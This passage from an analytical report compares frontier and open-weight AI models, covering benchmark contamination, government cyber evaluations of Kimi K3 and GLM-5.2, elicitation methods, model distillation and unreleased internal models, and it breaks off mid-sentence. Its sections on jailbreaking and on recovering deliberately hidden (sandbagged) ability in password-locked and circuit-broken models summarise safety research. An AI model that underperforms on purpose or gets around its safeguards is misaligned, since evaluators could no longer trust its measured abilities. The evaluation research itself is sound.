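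Contamination may not account for all of this difference. Artificial Analysis also replaced easier tests with harder ones, including long software and science tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. In CAISI's tests, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 16 on PortBench, a private one. Contamination would produce that pattern, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of tasks. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so publication alone doesn't guarantee a high score. A more convincing check would compare old and new questions of the same type and difficulty.

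GPT-5.5 and Claude may also have been trained on the same public test questions as V4. This contamination shrinks the measured gap only if it raised the weaker model's score more.

Held-out tests reduce the risk of memorisation, but outsiders cannot easily check their quality. When CAISI published V4's results, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench. Even tests that outsiders can examine may be flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and verified only one. It judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Wrong answer keys or impossible tasks can hide a stronger model's advantage over a weaker one, even if neither has seen the questions.

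### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Testers have less to work with when a model's weights are not yet public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They reported that the way K3 was hosted limited them to selected tests.

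The institutes estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. The institutes also ran K3 ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
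|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% (average) |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model took full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average) |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 (best two) |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average ExploitBench score of 76.2% for leading US models, which it does not name.

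The result depends partly on which US models the institutes used for comparison. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, published two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. K3's 32% is much closer to those scores than to the newest models' average. The two reports may not be exactly comparable, though, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24% in the later one.

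The samples were small too. K3 completed one of ten attacks, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. It took full control in none of 41 tasks, which is stronger evidence and suggests that it would rarely succeed at tasks of that kind. K3 was well behind the leaders in both tests, so that finding is more secure than any estimate of the size of the gap. Its one complete attack also showed that it could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without human help once it had initial access.

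The institutes tested the US models with their safety filters switched off, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. This was the right comparison for measuring capability, but a Chinese institute with access only to the public API could not have run that comparison.

Tests on the released weights could have settled some of these doubts. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI said it would run its usual cyber tests on K3 once the weights were out. Moonshot has since published them, but neither institute appears to have reported the results as of early December. The institutes updated the joint assessment on August 12 and still called it preliminary. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. That figure concerns general ability,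 so it neither confirms nor contradicts the cyber result.

### How many months behind?

Several other groups have estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the leaders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Raschka uses the company's Progress Index, a newer scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI (2026) uses its own index of general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity version of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

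| Source | Model | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, five fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, four fields | About 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
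| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days |

The two estimates for V4 differ by almost six months. The Intelligence Index matched V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, while CAISI matched it with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The two sources differ mainly in their choice of tests, and CAISI's included several on which V4 did badly. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, at under three months.

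Estimates of the lag also depend on the end date used. Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score, and counts the days from then to the present. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on the Progress Index 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The 64-day figure is more useful for comparing how quickly the two companies develop models, while the 93-day figure is more useful to someone choosing a model today.

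CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while most of the other groups compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons often give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Amazon, an American company, also publishes an open-weight model, Ergo, which was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. Chinese companies also sell closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and an estimate based only on open-weight models would miss any closed ones that were ahead of them.

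Open-weight models seem to be further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about four months in general and about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity also tend to be longer than general ones. CAISI's July report is an exception, with a lag of only about four months, because it matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

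AISI reached the same match using different tests. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Two institutes with separate sets of tasks therefore agreed on a fairly specific result, which is some of the best evidence that outside tests can give consistent answers. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives that result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

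Converting scores to months adds uncertainty, because the best models don't improve at a steady rate. In May, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which were released more than eight months apart. Averaging over several models, as Epoch AI does, gives a steadier figure.

By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger difference in ability.

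Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a line through the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When Raschka published on December 3, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on the Progress Index.

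For a government preparing for cyberattacks, the estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity are more relevant than the shorter general estimates. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It warns that the lag may change, because it could not tell from its tests whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

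## How much do the tester's methods change the result?

A benchmark score depends on the tester's methods as well as the model. The tester writes the prompt, chooses the tools, decides how many tries the model gets and stops the test when the budget runs out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so most scores are lower bounds on capability. It can also reverse a ranking if it lowers the stronger model's score more than the weaker one's.

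### Prompts and worked examples

The easiest thing for a tester to change is the wording of the prompt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave several of Anthropic's Claude models five multiple-choice science tests, using one prompt that asked for the answer straight away and others that asked the model to reason first. Averaged over the models, the best reasoning prompt beat the direct one by 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, 17 on questions about cloning DNA, and only 1 on a test that mostly requires recalling biology. Picking the best of several prompts after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain a little, but probably by far less than 25 points. Models that always reason before answering, such as GPT-6 Astra, probably gain less from being asked to reason.

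A tester can also put worked examples in the prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks under four setups, one of which included worked examples. The examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% across the four setups, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and chance could move a score by about two. The paper also cites another team's finding that the examples supplied with the airline part of the same benchmark overlapped with its test questions. Worked examples can therefore raise a score by giving away answers.

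### Tools and agent software

For longer tasks, the tester needs agent software, often called a harness or scaffold. It gives the model instructions, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results and trims the conversation when it gets too long.

The harness, the software used to run a model, can greatly change the model's score. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* that the model scored 42% with a harness called CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page reports that the same model scored 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software, at about half the cost. Claude Sonnet 4, released six months earlier, scored 47% with Claude Code, so a tester who ran it with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent could have ranked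 the older model higher. After correcting some grading errors, the organisers said in *CORE-Bench Hard* that they considered the benchmark solved. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a smaller gap on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code.

Many such comparisons rely on a single run of each combination, although scores change even when a tester repeats a test exactly. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard software tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of 12 comparisons. Some differences were larger.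 Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode harness, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that had reached the length limit, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hard tasks with OpenCode than with a simpler harness.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) similarly found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's default harness. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harness designs on general assistant tasks and found a 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. One design had different tools from the others, which may account for part of the gap. A software fault also spoiled many runs, and counting those runs as failures would have halved the gap to 14 points.

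These results are compatible if most well-maintained harnesses perform about equally and a badly fitted one lowers the score substantially. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A tester can catch faults of this size by first reproducing a score the developer has published, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

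Tools can also make a model look stronger than it is. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* tries is

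P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Kimi K3 completed one of its ten simulated network attacks. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can make ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, because the probability that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The formula applies to a single task, and it can badly mislead a tester who puts a benchmark average into it. Suppose a model averages 10% because it always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its score after ten tries is still 10%. If it solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its score after ten tries is about 45%.

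Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that real benchmarks contain many tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails. If a model had a 50% chance of passing every task, two runs would disagree on half of them (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Even if the chance were 84%, the highest pass rate on the 45 hard tasks, two runs would disagree on about 26%. The actual runs typically disagreed on 13% of those tasks.

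Repeated tries at a single task can also have correlated results. A model may misread a question the same way every time, especially at a low temperature, and a broken tool can ruin every run. Tries within one conversation are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AISI let six Claude and GPT models keep submitting answers within a conversation and gave credit if any of them was right. This raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 when they were not.

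A tester should count the best of several tries only when the user could tell which one was best. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, but a patient given ten different medical answers can't tell which is right, so the average score is a better guide to what the patient will get. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

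### Token budgets and reasoning settings

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models could complete longer cybersecurity tasks when the institute raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that AISI later gave Kimi K3, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

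The gains vary greatly from test to test. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published limits with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
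| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro show small gains partly because their usual limits are already high. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on those two tests rose by about 25%.

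A token limit that is too low can hide an ability almost completely. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed one of 48 attempts at building circuit simulations, because it used up its tokens before it had written anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. But more tokens do little for a model that lacks the necessary skill. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

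AISI also found that newer models make better use of extra tokens. Its estimate of the rate of progress in cybersecurity was about 60% higher with the 50-million-token limit than with the 2.5-million-token one. A tester with a small token budget may therefore underestimate a leading model's advantage over an older or weaker one. But at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, 50 million tokens cost at least $400 per attempt, before any discount for text the service has already processed.

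The reasoning setting can also change a model's score. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models work with large company databases, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the same 210 tasks at each setting and scored 32.6 at the lowest, 49.6 at medium, 55.5 at high and 59.5 at extra-high. Kimi K3 gained about 16 points between its lowest and highest settings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained only about 4, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better at high than at medium.

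More reasoning doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what a finished program does, a Claude Opus model's success rate fell from 51.7% at the low reasoning setting to 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high. Those figures match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so the decline may amount to only two tasks. A tester who wants a model's best score should still try more than one setting.

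### Refusals and attempts to get past them

Safeguards can lower scores, especially on long tasks, because one blocked request can end the attempt. If a filter blocks 1% of requests at random, a task that needs 50 requests will finish without a block only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). Even on general assistant tasks, Starace lost some runs to content filters. The tester can leave blocked tasks out of the score, but those are likely to include the dangerous tasks a government most wants to know about.

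Some testers try to get answers that a model's safeguards are meant to block. Developers and government institutes use this method, adversarial elicitation (commonly called jailbreaking), to find out whether the safeguards hold. It can also help a tester estimate what the model could do without them, but only if the answers are as good as the model's best.

Early evidence suggested that jailbreaking a model often makes its answers less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 91%, and that more capable models did not lose less. Zhu and colleagues got a different result with newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to science questions that the models would also answer normally, so they could compare accuracy with and without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning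 setting lost 7.7%.

The losses were larger on tests that need more reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the test of recalled biology. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals still lost 40% on average. Multiple-choice results may therefore overstate how well adversarial elicitation would work on long, practical tasks.

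Most of the methods were also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues tried them on 25 harmful biology requests, using models protected by Anthropic's filters. The strongest got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A few others often succeeded but reduced accuracy more, in some cases by about a third. The rest almost always failed. An expert team could therefore get close to a model's best answers on some tests, while a less skilled one would mostly see refusals or weakened answers. On questions the model normally refuses, neither team could tell how much accuracy it had lost, because it would have no ordinary score for comparison.

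### Recovering ability that someone has hidden

A tester who improves a model's score usually can't tell how much ability remains undiscovered, because nobody knows the model's true limit. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues solved this problem by hiding abilities they had already measured. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

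The experiments used models with 7 billion weights, from DeepSeek for programming and mathematics and from Mistral for multiple-choice questions. On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solution cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability that was already there. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance on other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

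Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. This could be a serious limitation when testing for abilities that exceed those of human experts, since nobody could write good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and needs no examples. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

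Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides password-locked models, they tested "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal activity also changes when the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. Direct changes to the models' internal activity failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

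*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested both kinds of model, using two versions of Mistral. The "base" version was trained only to predict text, and the "instruct" version was then trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy without the password. "Light" fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

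| Model | Five worked examples | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Worked examples did better on the password-locked models, and fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken ones, so a tester who tried only one method would have missed a lot. The poor fine-tuning results don't necessarily contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four training examples in their main experiments. If they did the same here, they had far fewer than the few hundred that the earlier multiple-choice tests required.

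In those main experiments, they simply told models to do badly on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 16.5% under that instruction, and light fine-tuning on four examples raised it to 74.5%. Five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. Prompting can therefore work very well on one model and lower another's score, and a tester who doesn't know a model's true ability can't tell from a low score whether the prompting worked.

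Le and colleagues also recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance in 11 password-locked models by changing their internal activity, without retraining them. The method failed on circuit-broken models. It also relied on first recording each model's activity with the password present, so a tester facing an unfamiliar model would need another way to get honest answers for comparison. Real cases may also be harder, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

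### What an outsider can control

Anyone with an ordinary API account can change the prompt, add examples, supply tools and agent software, and run a task many times. They can also set a large token budget, up to the service's limits, and can usually choose the reasoning setting. A rival with enough money and skill can therefore use most of the methods the developer's own testers use, for tasks the service allows.

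A tester needs the developer's help to switch off the filters or fine-tune a closed model. When prompting fails, a tester could fine-tune a private copy on good solutions to one set of tasks and then test it on another, but the developer could inspect or reject the examples and keep its filters running on the copy. Greenblatt, Niyigaba and their colleagues fine-tuned models whose weights they held, so their results do not show how well fine-tuning through a restricted commercial service would work. OpenAI has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers.

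Changing a model's internal activity requires access to the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with that access can usually fine-tune the model anyway. A rival studying a closed model can do neither, so it has to rely on prompting. *The Elicitation Game* found that prompting failed to recover hidden programming ability.

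## What do developers keep out of outsiders' reach?

Better prompting cannot help a tester study a model that outsiders can't access. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. During that time, customers have only the previous model.

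### Models that stay inside the company

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's internal systems. On April 7, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and offered it, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software. The company decided against a general release largely because of the model's hacking skills, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

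*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) reports that OpenAI gave METR GPT-5 for testing four weeks before releasing it in August 2025. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) describes another OpenAI model from that summer, which performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was still months from release. A year later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra over cyber concerns. OpenAI released it in September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Some models have no release date. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

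| Model | Inside the company by | Outside access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | At least 28 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Summer 2025 | Months away in August 2025 | Several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, selected partners only | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 10, 2026 | September 3, 2026, limited organisations first | At least 24 days |
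| Research version of Claude | November 2026 | None by November 24, 2026 | Unknown |

Most of these delays are minimums. METR had access to GPT-5 by July 10, for example, but OpenAI's staff probably had it earlier.

An estimate of a company's best model from its public service is out of date by at least the length of the release delay. CAISI's ratings imply that leading US models gained roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 75 points, which raises the odds of solving a given task by about half. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most, so this calculation would have underestimated the company's best model in March.

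Delays also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose company B's public models trail company A's by *L* months, and the two hold their models back for g_A and g_B months. Then

lag between their best internal models = L + g_A − g_B

If company B's releases trail company A's by four months, and A waits three months before each release while B waits one, B is actually six months behind. If A instead waits one month and B waits five, they are level. This calculation assumes that both companies eventually release everything, so it fails if one of them never releases its best models. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models compares only released models, so it leaves out both delays.

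Outsiders can learn a little about unreleased models from the people who use them. More than two dozen sources told Mills that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the public ones. The gap is probably real, given the number of sources, but they did not measure it. The Riemann proof is firmer evidence, but only of mathematical ability, and outsiders can infer little from it about the model's running costs or skill at hacking. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that early access to Astra had brought some of the company's plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has reason to praise OpenAI's own product, but the remark does suggest that the internal lead was useful.

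The gap between developers' internal and public models could become permanent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only four expected a public release. One researcher thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. An outsider who correctly measured the size of a cheaper model would then learn very little about the larger one.

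### What ordinary customers see

Developers also limit what customers can see of the models they do release. Many US companies hide their models' reasoning so that rivals can't train on it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). This also makes it harder for testers to see why a model got an answer wrong. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models with the raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

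Access also varies by country. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese institute can't legitimately test Claude through an ordinary account. CAISI can run most leading Chinese models on its own servers, so the US government can measure them much more thoroughly than the Chinese government can measure American ones, at least by open means. Releases are sometimes delayed even in allied countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by four US companies and notes that some models reached those markets late or not at all.

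Other limits depend on the customer. For example, only verified organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Access can also narrow after release. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions that Claude Fable 5 became restricted on June 12, 2026.

Anthropic's option to have another Claude model answer refused requests can also lower a test score if the substitute is weaker. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of cybersecurity tasks and its substitute solves 30%. If a fifth of the tasks go to the substitute, the tester would measure 62% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). Anthropic labels these replies, but an unlabelled switch, such as a reseller secretly substituting a cheaper model, would be much harder to notice.

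### Hacking skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also leave a skill out of a model before releasing it. When Moonshot prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro for release as an open-weight model, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

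| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills. So the cuts probably affected only that stage and left what K3 had already learned intact. K3.1 Pro also improved at programming in general, which may have helped it exploit flaws.

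Moonshot had already built a stronger model than the one it released, so the released model's score understates what the company could build. Even the stronger model's 90.5% is only a lower bound, since a developer that wanted a hacking model could add attack material instead of merely leaving it in. A tester with only the released weights would have seen a large improvement over K3 and no sign that anything was missing. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. Outsiders know about the stronger model only from that account, and they still can't test it.

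Better elicitation would not solve this problem. In the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues studied, a single example could bring back a skill because the model still had it. K3.1 Pro may never have learned some of the missing skills, so a tester would have to teach them. Anyone with the weights can try to teach them by fine-tuning the model on attack material, but the result would partly reflect the tester's data and expertise.

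The Chinese company Z.ai instead delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay withholds the full model from outsiders temporarily, whereas Moonshot's cuts withhold the stronger version permanently unless the company reverses its decision.

### The owner can see the questions

A rival that probes a closed model also reveals information about itself. According to CNAS, the company running the service can observe details such as the prompts and replies, the account's payment information, the network address and the pattern of requests over time.

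In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, they wanted to train their own models on the replies. It identified the companies by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity.

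| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
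| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic could therefore see which skills a competitor wanted and how quickly it reacted to a release.

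In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, quotes no reply from the three companies accused in February, but describes a sceptical public reaction. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books to train its models. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accusations are true. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another think tank, notes more relevantly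 that the counts are company allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Anthropic's evidence about who sent the requests seems stronger than its evidence about why. Several kinds of record point to the same companies, but Anthropic had to infer their purpose from the prompts. Thirteen million exchanges are hard to explain as testing. DeepSeek's 150,000 are easier to explain that way, since asking Li's 1,400 factual questions 100 times each would take 140,000. But Anthropic also says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be more useful for training a model than for measuring Claude's ability.

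A benchmark that asks a few thousand questions once each would attract much less attention than these campaigns, although the developer could still read the questions. NightVision, by contrast, needs about 5 billion requests, roughly 300 times as many as the three companies made combined.

Developers don't see everything that users do with their models. According to CNAS, Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their prompts and replies with the companies whose models it hosts. Each host also sees only its own part of a campaign that uses several services. Anthropic has responded to the campaigns by sharing information with other companies and strengthening identity checks for the types of account the campaigns exploited most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's replies less useful for training rival models. If it used these methods only on suspicious accounts,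 a suspected rival might not see the same replies as an ordinary customer.

### What distillation passes on

In the simplest form of distillation, a company sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the replies. For a prompt *x* and a reply made up of tokens y_1 to y_n, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

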